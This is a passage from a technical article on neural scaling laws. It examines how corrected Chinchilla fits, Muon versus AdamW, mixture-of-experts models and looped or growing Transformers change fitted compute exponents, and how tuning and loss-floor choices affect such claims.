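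The early stop also made the margins of error far too narrow. The paper gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the split exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues had fewer than 500. The faulty fit also implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although they had trained Chinchilla with 20. The corrected fit implies about 20.

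| | Published fit, unrounded | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for model size | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for data | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for compute | 0.155 | 0.178 |

The compute exponent rose by 15 per cent with no new training runs. This increase is nearly as large as the 18 per cent difference between LSTMs and Transformers in Droppo and Elibol's speech experiments.

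The corrected fit's larger exponent doesn't mean that models will do better. Both fits in the table predict a loss of 2.55 at 10^20 FLOP. At 10^26 FLOP, the corrected fit predicts 1.88 and the published fit predicts 1.79, because the corrected fit has a higher floor. A fitting program can raise the floor and the exponent together with little effect on the middle of the curve.

The correction also lowers the estimate of 3.7, which Gundlach and colleagues calculated with the rounded constants. With the corrected constants, switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 2.3. This factor still grows with compute, but more slowly.

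*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, this time in the parabola method, which Meta, DeepSeek and many others have adopted. The real curve of loss against model size is lopsided unless model size and data have the same exponent, so the bottom of a fitted parabola misses the true optimum, even with perfect, noise-free data. If the tested sizes are centred on the optimum at every budget, the estimate is off by the same proportion each time, so the split exponent is correct but the recommended model size is wrong. Real experiments are not centred this neatly. For Meta's Llama 3, Czech and colleagues estimate that the method recommended about 60 per cent too many tokens, wasting 6.5 per cent of a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $1.4 million.

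A 6.5 per cent error in compute is a small loss for a project of that size. It matters much less than an error in the slope, whose effect grows the further the line is extended.

### Curves with bends and curves with ceilings

A power law with a floor can bend only by gradually flattening. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a more flexible formula in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). On logarithmic axes, it joins several straight segments with smooth bends. Each bend adds three numbers to the fit, for its location, its sharpness and the change in slope. The formula can fit curves that steepen or flatten, as well as those where performance temporarily gets worse.

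With such a curve, a method has more than one exponent. Two methods might share the same slopes but bend at different budgets, and between the bends one of them would look fundamentally better. Fitting the curve also takes more data because it has more adjustable parameters, and a bend beyond the largest training run may be undetectable in smaller runs.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* uses a simpler version, a floor plus two power laws, with the same floor for every method it compares. The loss under Kaplan's rule also has this form, with a steep model-size term that dominates in small runs and a shallow text term that dominates in large ones.

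*On the origin of neural scaling laws* argues against relying on the Chinchilla formula at all, because it has little theoretical support and often fits poorly. A small neural network trained to predict loss from model size and data had clearly lower errors than the formula. Such a network is good for filling in gaps between training runs, but it is less useful for comparing slopes, since it has no exponent and there is no particular reason to expect it to be accurate far outside its data.

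In reinforcement learning, researchers usually measure progress by the share of test problems a model solves, which can't go above 100 per cent and often levels off well before that. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to such scores. One number in their formula sets the ceiling that the score approaches. Two others describe efficiency by specifying how much compute it takes to get halfway there and how sharply the score rises.

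Suppose method X levels off at 50 per cent and reaches half that level after 1,000 hours of computing, while method Y levels off at 60 per cent but needs 4,000 hours to reach half its level. If both curves rise equally sharply from zero, X leads by 25 per cent to 12 after 1,000 hours. They draw level at 14,000 hours, and by 100,000 hours Y leads by about 58 to 50. Y's advantage above 50 per cent can't be expressed as a finite compute multiplier, because no amount of extra computing would take X past that level.

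Khatri and colleagues found that many design choices mainly changed efficiency and left the ceiling about where it was. Some did raise the ceiling, including calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision. A higher ceiling is therefore not reliable evidence of a fundamental insight, since a fix to the arithmetic can produce one. Slope is even less reliable on these curves, because every S-shaped curve is steep in the middle and flat at the end.

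### What a claim about an exponent should report

A claim that a new method has a better exponent should first state the range of compute in the fit, and both methods should cover the same range. Extending the lines a little is usually safe. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that scaling laws from small models predicted well across one further order of magnitude. Beyond that, estimates from separate sets of 128 runs diverged, mainly because each set gave a different floor. If such curves are extended far enough, the ranking of methods depends largely on the estimated floors.

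Researchers therefore need to report the floor and how they chose it. Two methods tested on the same text should normally share a floor. Published floors for similar web text range from 1.68 to 2.01, so the comparison is worth repeating with several values. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the LSTM and the Transformer, and found that floors from 1.6 to 2.2 had relatively little effect on the fitted exponents.

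Each method also needs its own tuning at several model sizes, which takes a lot of compute. Porian and colleagues used 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP to search for good settings, more than the 1.5 × 10^20 they used for a scaling experiment with a fixed schedule. They thought in hindsight that a search using less than a tenth as much compute would have been enough. Skipping this tuning is risky because poor tuning at small sizes can create a difference in slope by itself.

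The best check on a fitted scaling curve is to predict the loss of a larger run before training it. Porian and colleagues did this with a 901-million-parameter model at about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly three times the largest budget in their fit, and its loss fell on the predicted curve. Curves from their badly tuned setups extrapolated poorly, so a missed prediction can result from bad tuning as well as a bad formula. A comparison of two methods needs a larger run of each, because an error in the old method's curve changes the multiplier as much as an error in the new one's.

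*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends looking at the pattern of errors too. If a fitted line is too high at both ends and too low in the middle, the true curve probably bends. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that researchers should repeat runs with different random starting values. Otherwise they can't tell a small change in slope from chance.

The margin of error should cover the spread among curves that fit the data about equally well, as well as the scatter of points around one curve. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the standard Chinchilla procedure to fit a curve to each of four real sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and the runs for Llama 3. They then searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. When these curves were extended to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most optimistic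 and most pessimistic estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

Some of that ambiguity arose because the standard procedure failed to find the best fit, and a more thorough search would reduce it. But on artificial data, two curves within 1 per cent of the best possible fit still gave predictions that differed 75-fold. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose an algorithm that finds the whole range of predictions from nearly optimal fits, so that researchers can report the range instead of one curve. Because some errors will affect both curves alike, comparing two methods with a shared floor should remove part of the uncertainty, but it is unlikely to remove all of it.

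Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and Transformers meets more of these conditions than most, because it uses the same floor for both architectures and tunes each separately. The statistical intervals for the exponents are at most 0.001 either way, but the researchers say that tuning, the floor and the data are probably larger sources of error. When they changed the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent, holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, their estimate of total progress ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A larger LSTM run would narrow that range more than any further analysis of the small runs.

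## Changing the optimizer: from AdamW to Muon

The tuning mistakes behind Kaplan's rule hurt small models most. Settings chosen for a small model can also work badly in a large one, making a good method seem to lose its advantage with scale. Research on Muon, which has begun to replace the standard optimizer AdamW since 2025, has repeatedly encountered this problem. Different groups have found that Muon's compute saving shrinks, stays the same or increases as models grow.

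### What an optimizer does

At each training step, the computer runs the model on a batch of text and calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change as each parameter increased. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change in the parameters. The simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters, so parameters with small gradients hardly change.

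AdamW corrects for this. For each parameter θ, it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. It then makes the update

θ ← θ − η·(m/(√v + ε) + λθ)

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays steady, m/√v is close to 1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size. As *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) explains, the size of the update therefore depends on the learning rate, not the size of the gradient. The term λθ is weight decay, which keeps the parameters from growing too large by pulling each one slightly towards zero.

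Most of a Transformer's parameters belong to matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon treats each matrix as a whole. Any matrix is a sum of independent patterns, each of which responds to one combination of inputs and has a strength called its singular value. Muon takes the running average of the gradient, keeps its patterns and sets all their strengths to about 1. If the average is UΣVᵀ, with the strengths in Σ, Muon uses UVᵀ.

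Suppose a 2×2 weight matrix has a steady gradient with rows (1.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.01). This gradient contains a strong pattern, of strength 2, that responds to the sum of the two inputs, and a weak pattern, of strength 0.02, that responds to their difference. AdamW turns all four numbers into roughly 1, which erases the weak pattern. Muon produces the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), giving both patterns strength 1, so the model also learns from the weak one.

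Calculating the patterns exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with five rounds of matrix multiplication. AdamW still updates the parameters that Muon doesn't suit, including those that represent the vocabulary.

### A twofold gain

*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares the two optimizers on five models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 9 to 39 billion tokens. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, searched for AdamW's best settings, then rescaled Muon's updates to the typical size of AdamW's so that Muon could use the same settings. Muon matched AdamW with about 52 per cent of the compute, a 1.9-fold gain.

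In earlier trials, Muon's gain over AdamW had faded in larger models trained on more text. The original version had no weight decay, and some parameters grew too large. When Liu and colleagues added weight decay, Muon beat AdamW in an 800-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, about five times the compute-optimal amount. Someone who had seen only the earlier trials might have concluded that Muon scales badly.

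The fitted exponents are 0.052 for Muon and 0.054 for AdamW. Taken literally, these imply that Muon's gain falls by about 8 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute, so a twofold gain would shrink to about 1.2-fold over six orders of magnitude. But the exponents are rounded to three decimal places, and rounding alone means the final gain could be anywhere from 0.9-fold to 1.5-fold. As in the xLSTM study, leaving the loss floor out of the fits may also have made Muon's curve look flatter. The fits are therefore not good evidence that Muon's slope is worse.

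Moonshot then used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. After 1.2 trillion tokens, it solved 37 per cent of the problems in a programming test, compared with 29 per cent for a version trained with AdamW. The two versions scored almost the same on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

### A gain that shrinks

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many new optimizers looked good because researchers had compared them with a badly tuned AdamW. They found that changing only the learning rate in a widely used recipe, originally from GPT-3, could make AdamW twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Many papers had claimed a speedup of that size for a new optimizer.

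They tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of text. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. They estimated each alternative's gain from how much text AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

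The largest gains over AdamW fell from about 1.4-fold in the smallest models to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. But when Wen and colleagues kept the model size fixed and trained on more text, the gains from Muon and similar optimizers grew. Larger training runs usually involve both a bigger model and more text, so whether the gains shrink or grow depends on how researchers increase compute.

Curves fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Larger experiments haven't shown such a reversal. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared the optimizers on two mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, trained with about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and Muon matched or beat AdamW. These models use only 3 and 8 billion parameters for each token, so they don't test the prediction exactly. Developers have adopted Muon or its variants for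 Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, according to PyTorch and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

Batch size may account for part of the disagreement. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens than AdamW in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that this advantage stayed constant or grew as batches got larger. Big training runs usually use big batches. If researchers increase batch size along with model size, they could mistake a gain from larger batches for a gain from larger models.

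### A steady gain with the right settings

Searching for the best settings for a very large model takes too much compute, so researchers usually tune a small one and use a formula to calculate settings for larger sizes. This method is called hyperparameter transfer. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that the right formula depends on the optimizer.

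When a layer doubles in width, each output is a sum over twice as many inputs. AdamW changes every parameter by about the same amount, so at the same learning rate each update would shift the outputs about twice as far. Its learning rate should therefore be inversely proportional to width. Muon instead sets the strength of whole patterns in the update, so its learning rate should stay the same for most matrices.

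Qiu and colleagues found that the strength of weight decay at each step, η times λ, should be inversely proportional to model width for both optimizers. With AdamW, λ can stay fixed because η already falls as width grows, but with Muon η stays the same, so λ has to fall instead. Keeping λ fixed, as with AdamW, will give large Muon models too much weight decay.

Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimizer thoroughly at 190 million parameters, then used these rules to adjust the settings for models of up to 1.4 billion, with 20 tokens per parameter. Muon's gain stayed near 1.4-fold, meaning that AdamW needed about 40 per cent more compute, or that Muon used about 29 per cent less. SOAP and Shampoo, two other optimizers that work on whole matrices, did about as well. When they left the settings unchanged as the models grew, the gains quickly disappeared. When they reduced Muon's learning rate with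 width, as AdamW requires, its gain at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1-fold.

They also tried doubling and halving their settings in the larger models, and none of these changes lowered the loss. This makes it unlikely that they had given AdamW poor settings.

Wrong settings might explain the shrinking gain that Wen and colleagues found. Their procedure identified the learning rate as the only Muon setting that needed to change with scale, so they kept λ fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, they checked their extrapolated settings with a full search only for AdamW. Both choices could have put Muon at a disadvantage in the largest models. But the studies also used different text and batch sizes, which Qiu and colleagues say makes the results difficult to reconcile fully.

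A smaller study, *Muon* (2025), found a roughly twofold gain that rose slightly with model size. But *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* found that Muon's advantage shrank in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters.

| Study | Source of Muon's settings | Muon's gain as models grew |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Reused from AdamW after matching update sizes | About 1.9-fold throughout |
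| *Muon* | Reused from AdamW after matching update sizes | About twofold, rising slightly |
| Wen and colleagues | Tuned in smaller models, then extrapolated | Fell to 1.1-fold |
| Qiu and colleagues | Tuned at the smallest size, then scaled by formula | Stayed near 1.4-fold |
| *Logarithmic-time Schedules* | Learning rate tuned in smaller models, then extrapolated | Shrank |

### Fitting separate exponents to each optimizer

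Fitting a scaling law to each optimizer may not settle whether switching to Muon changes the exponent. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) fits the Chinchilla formula to each optimizer separately, as part of a study with more than 250 training runs and models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The fitted exponents for AdamW are 0.49 for model size and 0.38 for data, compared with 0.40 and 0.27 for Muon. With the best split of compute between model size and data, these imply compute exponents of about 0.21 for AdamW and 0.16 for Muon.

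AdamW looks far better on this measure, but its fitted floor is 2.11, compared with 1.90 for Muon. Both optimizers were trained on the same text, so AdamW's steeper slope probably results from its higher fitted floor. The fits were also unstable, and the formula's constants changed enormously when Volkova and colleagues left out single runs and refitted it.

They then gave all the optimizers AdamW's exponents and floor, and fitted only two numbers for each alternative, one multiplying the model's effective size and the other multiplying the effective amount of text. The product of these numbers is the compute-equivalent gain, which is the same at every scale. For Muon it was about 2.0 in one family of models and 1.4 in another, so one research group found both gains that earlier papers had disagreed about.

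The shared formula fitted the training runs less closely than the separate ones. But when Volkova and colleagues fitted both versions to models below 1 billion parameters and predicted the loss at 1.5 billion, the shared formula had less than half the error. This is good evidence that the large differences between the fitted exponents were mostly noise. The result can't rule out a small real difference, because the shared formula assumes there isn't one.

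### A toy model in which the exponent changes

*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) argues that the choice of optimizer can change the exponent itself. Its evidence comes from random-feature regression, a simplified model of learning that is much easier to analyse than a Transformer.

Each input is a list of 1,000 random numbers, with the variance falling as a power of a number's position in the list. A fixed function turns each list into a target value. The model predicts this value from N random features, each a simple calculation on the input. The features do not change during training, and the model learns only how much weight to give each one, so the task is ordinary linear regression.

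Ramani and Jain measured how the error fell as N grew, using variance that declines at a rate they consider typical of natural language.

| Optimizer | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.118 ± 0.066 |
| Imitation of AdamW | 0.163 ± 0.069 |
| Imitation of Muon | 0.308 ± 0.026 |
| Full natural gradient | 0.314 ± 0.023 |

Doubling the number of features lowered the error by about 8 per cent with gradient descent and 20 per cent with the full natural gradient. Gradient descent learns high-variance patterns faster than low-variance ones. The natural gradient corrects for this, so the model learns all the patterns at the same rate. The difference between the two methods' scaling exponents was much smaller when the inputs varied more evenly.

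Ramani and Jain say this is more than a difference in speed, because the optimizer determines which patterns a model of a given size fails to learn. But gradient descent ran for only 2,000 steps at every model size, whereas natural gradient descent computed the solution directly. In linear regression, gradient descent would eventually reach nearly the same solution. The measured exponents therefore depend on when training stops, and a longer run would probably bring them closer together.

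Applying the result to language models is harder still. A Transformer learns its own features, which the toy model can't do, and the imitation of Muon leaves out the running average of gradients. If the exponents for AdamW and Muon had the same ratio in language models as in the toy model, Muon's gain would have grown nearly fourfold over the range of compute that Liu and colleagues tested. They found no such growth. Ramani and Jain acknowledge that the effect may weaken at scale, and propose training GPT-2-sized models with both optimizers to test this.

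Other theoretical work also allows the exponent to change. Volkova and colleagues analysed a simplified problem in which accelerated gradient descent has a larger exponent than ordinary gradient descent. They reconciled this with their shared exponents by assuming, rather than showing, that a further formula converts the theoretical loss into the real one. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) found a steeper curve for Muon than for SGD in a real language model with about 100 million parameters, but developers want to know whether Muon's curve is steeper than AdamW's.

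An optimizer can also change a scaling exponent for something other than loss. In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, Jha and Reagen (2026) measured how many independent directions a model used inside its feed-forward layers as they made those layers wider. For rare tokens, the exponent was 0.44 with AdamW and 1.02 with Muon, so doubling the width increased the number of directions by about 36 per cent with AdamW and roughly doubled it with Muon. This difference appeared even between models with the same loss. Muon evidently changes what a model learns internally, but this doesn't make its loss curve steeper.

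### An optimizer whose memory grows

The strongest case for a gain that grows with scale comes from *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, which introduces an optimizer called ADANA. AdamW's running average typically covers about the last ten steps, no matter how long training has run. ADANA's covers roughly the last eighth of the run so far, which is about 1,000 steps after 8,000 and 10,000 after 80,000. The paper argues that this suits language because each extra token adds less information as training continues, and the optimizer has to combine evidence over longer periods.

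A longer average also accumulates more noise, and a simple version of the idea made training unstable. ADANA therefore adds the current gradient to the average and limits the average's weight, which is (1 + t)^(1−κ) at step t. The researcher chooses κ. After 10,000 steps, the weight is about 4 if κ is 0.85 and 10 if κ is 0.75. ADANA also reduces weight decay over time, and this change alone improved AdamW by about 10 per cent.

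The experiments covered models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. With κ at 0.85, AdamW needed up to 40 per cent more compute to match ADANA, and the gap widened as models grew. With κ at 0.75, the gain shrank as models grew. Under the slope criterion, the same algorithm would count as a fundamental insight at one setting but not at the other. The better setting also depended on batch size, since 0.75 outperformed 0.85 when the batch was eight times larger.

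The paper's fitted exponents depend too heavily on the assumed floor to measure the change in slope, but a small change would explain the result. Compute increased 250-fold between the models with 186 million and 2.6 billion parameters. If ADANA's gain had grown from nothing to 1.4-fold over that range, the exponent would have needed to rise only from 0.050 to about 0.053.

### How a tuning error changes the slope

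Suppose Muon's true gain is 1.4-fold at every size and both optimizers have an exponent of 0.050. If a poor learning rate raises the loss of the largest Muon model by 1 per cent, the measured gain at that size falls to about 1.15-fold. If the largest AdamW model has the poor learning rate instead, the measured gain rises to about 1.7-fold. Muon's advantage would appear to shrink with scale in the first case and grow in the second, even though the true gain is constant.

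Compute-optimal training of a model with 1.4 billion parameters takes about 54 times as much compute as training one with 190 million. An error that grows steadily to 1 per cent over this range shifts the exponent by about 0.0025, half the increase reported for CompleteP.

CompleteP is a form of hyperparameter transfer that adjusts the learning rate and the strength of each layer's output as a network gets deeper. By the slope criterion, this formula for choosing settings would therefore be a fundamental insight, while Muon, which changes how a model learns from its gradients, would be engineering. Chen and colleagues classify Muon's gain as a constant factor, but add that small tuning details can influence whether a change affects the scaling law. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, by contrast, calls Muon's twofold saving "a qualitative shift".

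A defender of the slope criterion could insist on comparing methods only at their best settings for each model size. CompleteP's improvement would then count as a correction to the old curve. This rule is sensible for small models, but at commercial scale it would require many expensive training runs at each size. In practice, researchers compare each optimizer together with a formula for scaling its settings, and a better formula can change the slope as much as a better optimizer.

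## Mixture-of-experts, looped layers and models that grow in training

Changes to the network itself are a harder test of the slope criterion than a better formula for choosing settings, which is easy to dismiss as a repair. Since 2024, several groups have reported that modified Transformers save more compute as training runs get larger. Some of these models send each token to only a few specialized parts of the network, some run the same layers more than once, and some gain layers partway through training. All of them are still Transformers that learn to predict text, and few people would call any of them a new paradigm.

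### How mixture-of-experts models save compute

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of a dense Transformer's feed-forward networks with sets of alternative networks called experts. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the one or few with the highest scores. With 64 experts of the usual size and one expert per token, a layer stores 64 times as many feed-forward parameters as a dense layer but does almost the same amount of computation. Researchers therefore distinguish a model's total parameters from its active parameters, those that process a single token. The main drawback is that the computer has to store every expert in memory.

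### Does the saving shrink or grow?

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models with up to 512 experts per layer. Experts lowered the loss at every size they tried, but by less in larger models. Leaving out a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, their formula for the loss L is

log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d

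N is the number of active parameters and E is the number of experts. The term with c makes the benefit of experts depend on model size. For the best of three routing methods, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009, with logarithms to base 10. With these values, doubling the number of experts lowers the loss by about 3 per cent in a model with 10 million active parameters and 2 per cent in a model with a billion. Clark and colleagues calculated that the benefit would vanish at 937 billion active parameters with this method and at about 85 billion with the other two.

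But Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens. A model with 15 million active parameters got about 8,700 tokens per parameter, one with 870 million got about 150, and one with 937 billion would get 0.14. A fixed amount of text limits how low the loss can go, however large the model is, and extra experts reduce the loss by less as models approach that limit. Clark and colleagues warned that the vanishing point depends heavily on the number of tokens and should rise with more of them.

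In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) let the amount of training text grow with the model and also varied the size of the experts. Splitting every expert into 16 smaller ones, and sending each token to 16 of them instead of one, leaves the computation almost unchanged but gives the router many more combinations of experts to choose from. They concluded from more than 100 runs that the best mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. Beyond 10^25 FLOP, they expect a dense model to need more than 40 times as much.

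Krajewski and colleagues attribute the opposite conclusion in 2022 to the fixed amount of text. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) supports their criticism. It compares six scaling laws, and only the one by Clark and colleagues leaves out dataset size. But fixed data may not be the whole explanation. With 130 billion tokens and a trillion active parameters, Krajewski and colleagues' own formula still predicts a clearly lower loss for the mixture-of-experts model (about 1.73, compared with 2.01). Differences in routing probably mattered too. The lack of a loss floor in Clark and colleagues' formula may also have mattered, because a constant compute saving changes the total loss by a smaller percentage as the loss nears its floor.

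The growing saving also calls for caution. A saving that doubles over five orders of magnitude corresponds to an exponent about 6 per cent higher. Part of that increase comes from using smaller experts in larger runs. With expert size fixed, the published coefficients imply a rise of only about 2 per cent. Krajewski and colleagues' largest mixture-of-experts runs used slightly less than 10^20 FLOP, so the 40-fold figure is a very long extrapolation. For a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, they predict a loss of 1.37, well below the floors of 1.68 to 2.01 that other researchers have fitted to similar web text. Losses on different text aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is a reason to doubt the curve at that scale.

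### Larger mixture-of-experts experiments

For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models, after working out separate training settings for dense and mixture-of-experts models. They also found that the saving grows with compute. For a model that activates about 3 per cent of its experts for each token, their formula implies that the saving grows by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute, which corresponds to an exponent about 10 per cent higher.

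They predicted a sevenfold reduction in compute at 10^22 FLOP and tested it with two larger models. One was a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which each token used 0.85 billion, and the other was a dense model with 6.1 billion. After training on the same trillion tokens, the mixture-of-experts model had a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence for a large reduction at that scale but weaker evidence about the slope, because the slope estimate still depends on the smaller runs.

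Unlike Krajewski and colleagues, Tian and colleagues found that the best expert size stays about the same at every budget, and that splitting experts further makes the model worse. Theory doesn't settle whether experts should steepen the curve either. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants.

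The answer affects estimates of past progress. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts as a flat twofold gain in their 3,360-fold total at 2023 compute, also about 10^22 FLOP. Replacing that twofold gain with Tian and colleagues' sevenfold gain would raise the total to nearly 12,000-fold, more than half of the 22,000-fold estimate. Since gains from separate studies tend to overlap, the true increase would probably be smaller.

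### Looping, growth and the boundary operator

In 2026, Chen and colleagues looked for changes to the Transformer that raise the exponent. They divided the network's layers into a prelude that processes the input, a core in the middle, and a coda at the end that produces the prediction.

A looped model sends each token through its core more than once. With two passes, it does as much computation as two cores but stores the parameters of only one. In an "untied" model, each pass has its own parameters, so it is an ordinary, deeper model.

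Growth increases the number of passes through the core during training. Chen and colleagues started with two passes and switched to four somewhere between halfway and four-fifths of the way through. A looped model then uses the same core more often, while an untied model copies its trained cores and trains the copies separately. Either way, most of the training happens in a shallower network that takes less compute to run.

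The boundary operator acts before each pass through the core and again before the coda. Each Transformer layer adds its output to a running total, h, that passes through the network. The total gets larger with depth, so later layers make proportionally smaller changes. The operator replaces h with

Norm(h) + α·e

where Norm scales the total back to a standard size, e is the output of the prelude, and α is a number that the researchers choose. This takes almost no extra computation.

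Chen and colleagues tested each idea with a separate matched comparison. They tested the operator by adding it to an ordinary Transformer, keeping parameters and compute the same. They tested weight sharing by comparing looped and untied models with the same depth and computation, and growth by comparing models that grew with models that kept two passes throughout. Each design had its own settings and its own ratio of text to parameters, but all the fits used the same floor. The table shows each model's compute-equivalent gain over an ordinary Transformer. Some of the figures for looped models come from ratios that Chen and colleagues report.

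| Change to the ordinary Transformer | Gain at 10^18 FLOP | Gain at 10^20 FLOP | Implied rise in exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| More layers, no operator | 1.08 | 1.08 | None |
| Operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 | 2% |
| Operator, looped core, two passes | 1.10 | 1.26 | 3% |
| Operator, untied cores, two passes | 1.19 | 1.34 | 3% |
| Operator, looped core, growth to four passes | 1.12 | 1.36 | 4% |
| Operator, untied cores, growth to four passes | 1.30 | 1.55 | 4% |

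Looping by itself adds almost nothing here. The looped model with two passes does about as well as the model with only the operator, and Chen and colleagues conclude that sharing weights isn't enough to raise the exponent. Growth and the operator make the gain increase with compute.

They suggest that both changes avoid wasted depth. The best models get deeper as compute budgets grow, so the waste grows too if later layers contribute little or if a network can't use all its layers early in training. In an experiment that supports this explanation for the operator, Chen and colleagues enlarged models only by widening them, and the operator's gain no longer grew with compute. So the same operator can change the exponent or only the constant, depending on how researchers enlarge the model.

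### A rise of about 5 per cent

The last column of the table follows from the rule that the gain grows as C^(1 − α/β), where α is now the old exponent and β the new one. Between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, compute rises 100-fold and the gain from untied growth rises from 1.30 to 1.55, a factor of 1.19. Solving 100^(1 − α/β) = 1.19 gives 1 − α/β = 0.038, so β is about 4 per cent larger than α.

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text. The fitted gain was 1.6-fold at 10^20 FLOP and a projected 2.7-fold at 10^25. The gain thus grows by a factor of 1.69 over five orders of magnitude of compute, which means the exponent rises by nearly 5 per cent, for example from 0.050 to about 0.0525.

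This increase is about half that reported for CompleteP, the scheme for choosing settings, and much less than the 18 per cent difference between LSTMs and Transformers on speech. At this rate, the gain from growth would reach tenfold only at 17 orders of magnitude more compute than 10^20 FLOP. The 1.6-fold gain at 10^20 contributes nearly as much to the projected 2.7-fold gain at 10^25 as the higher exponent does.

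Tuning matters here too. When Chen and colleagues reused the ordinary Transformer's settings for the model with the operator, its loss rose by about 0.008 at one of the smaller sizes and the exponent gain disappeared. When each design had its own settings, further tuning changed the gains by at most 3 per cent. An error of that size at one end of the range would change the estimated rise of 4 per cent by less than one percentage point, so tuning probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

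### The 7.4-billion-parameter run

To check their forecast, Chen and colleagues trained a larger untied model that grew from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters. Training used 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about eight times the largest budget in the FineWeb-Edu fit. At that budget, the fitted curves imply a 1.8-fold advantage over an ordinary Transformer.

The model's loss was 0.03 lower than forecast, which is encouraging for growth, but an error of that size isn't negligible. On the Kaplan or Chinchilla curves, lowering the loss by 0.03 near 10^21 FLOP takes roughly 30 to 40 per cent more compute, whereas the predicted advantage rose by only about 12 per cent, from 1.6 to 1.8. The 1.8-fold figure also relies on a forecast for the ordinary Transformer. A matching run of the ordinary Transformer would show whether it also beats its forecast.

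The new model scored about the same as GPT-3 13B, a smaller version of OpenAI's 2020 model, on CORE, a set of 22 language tasks. GPT-3 13B used 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 19 times as much compute. Chen and colleagues call the roughly 20-fold figure "indicative rather than a controlled comparison". The two models were trained on different text, and the new one also used Muon and several refinements to the Transformer that came after GPT-3. GPT-3's CORE score is an estimate from a separate evaluation.

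Their own curves give a better idea of what growth and the operator contributed. Their ordinary Transformer would need 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as the growing model to reach the CORE scores of the GPT-3 models. That leaves a factor of roughly five to eight for everything else that changed after 2020.

### Why studies of looping disagree

The results for looping depend heavily on whether researchers compare models with the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation. A looped model does more computation than an ordinary one with the same number of parameters, so matching their computation usually means giving the looped model fewer parameters.

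*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) compared looped models with ordinary Transformers that had the same number of parameters and the same amount of data. The looped models performed better, and the best number of loops increased with compute when model size stayed fixed. This is useful to a developer who is short of memory, but the looped models used more compute, so the result doesn't show a compute saving.

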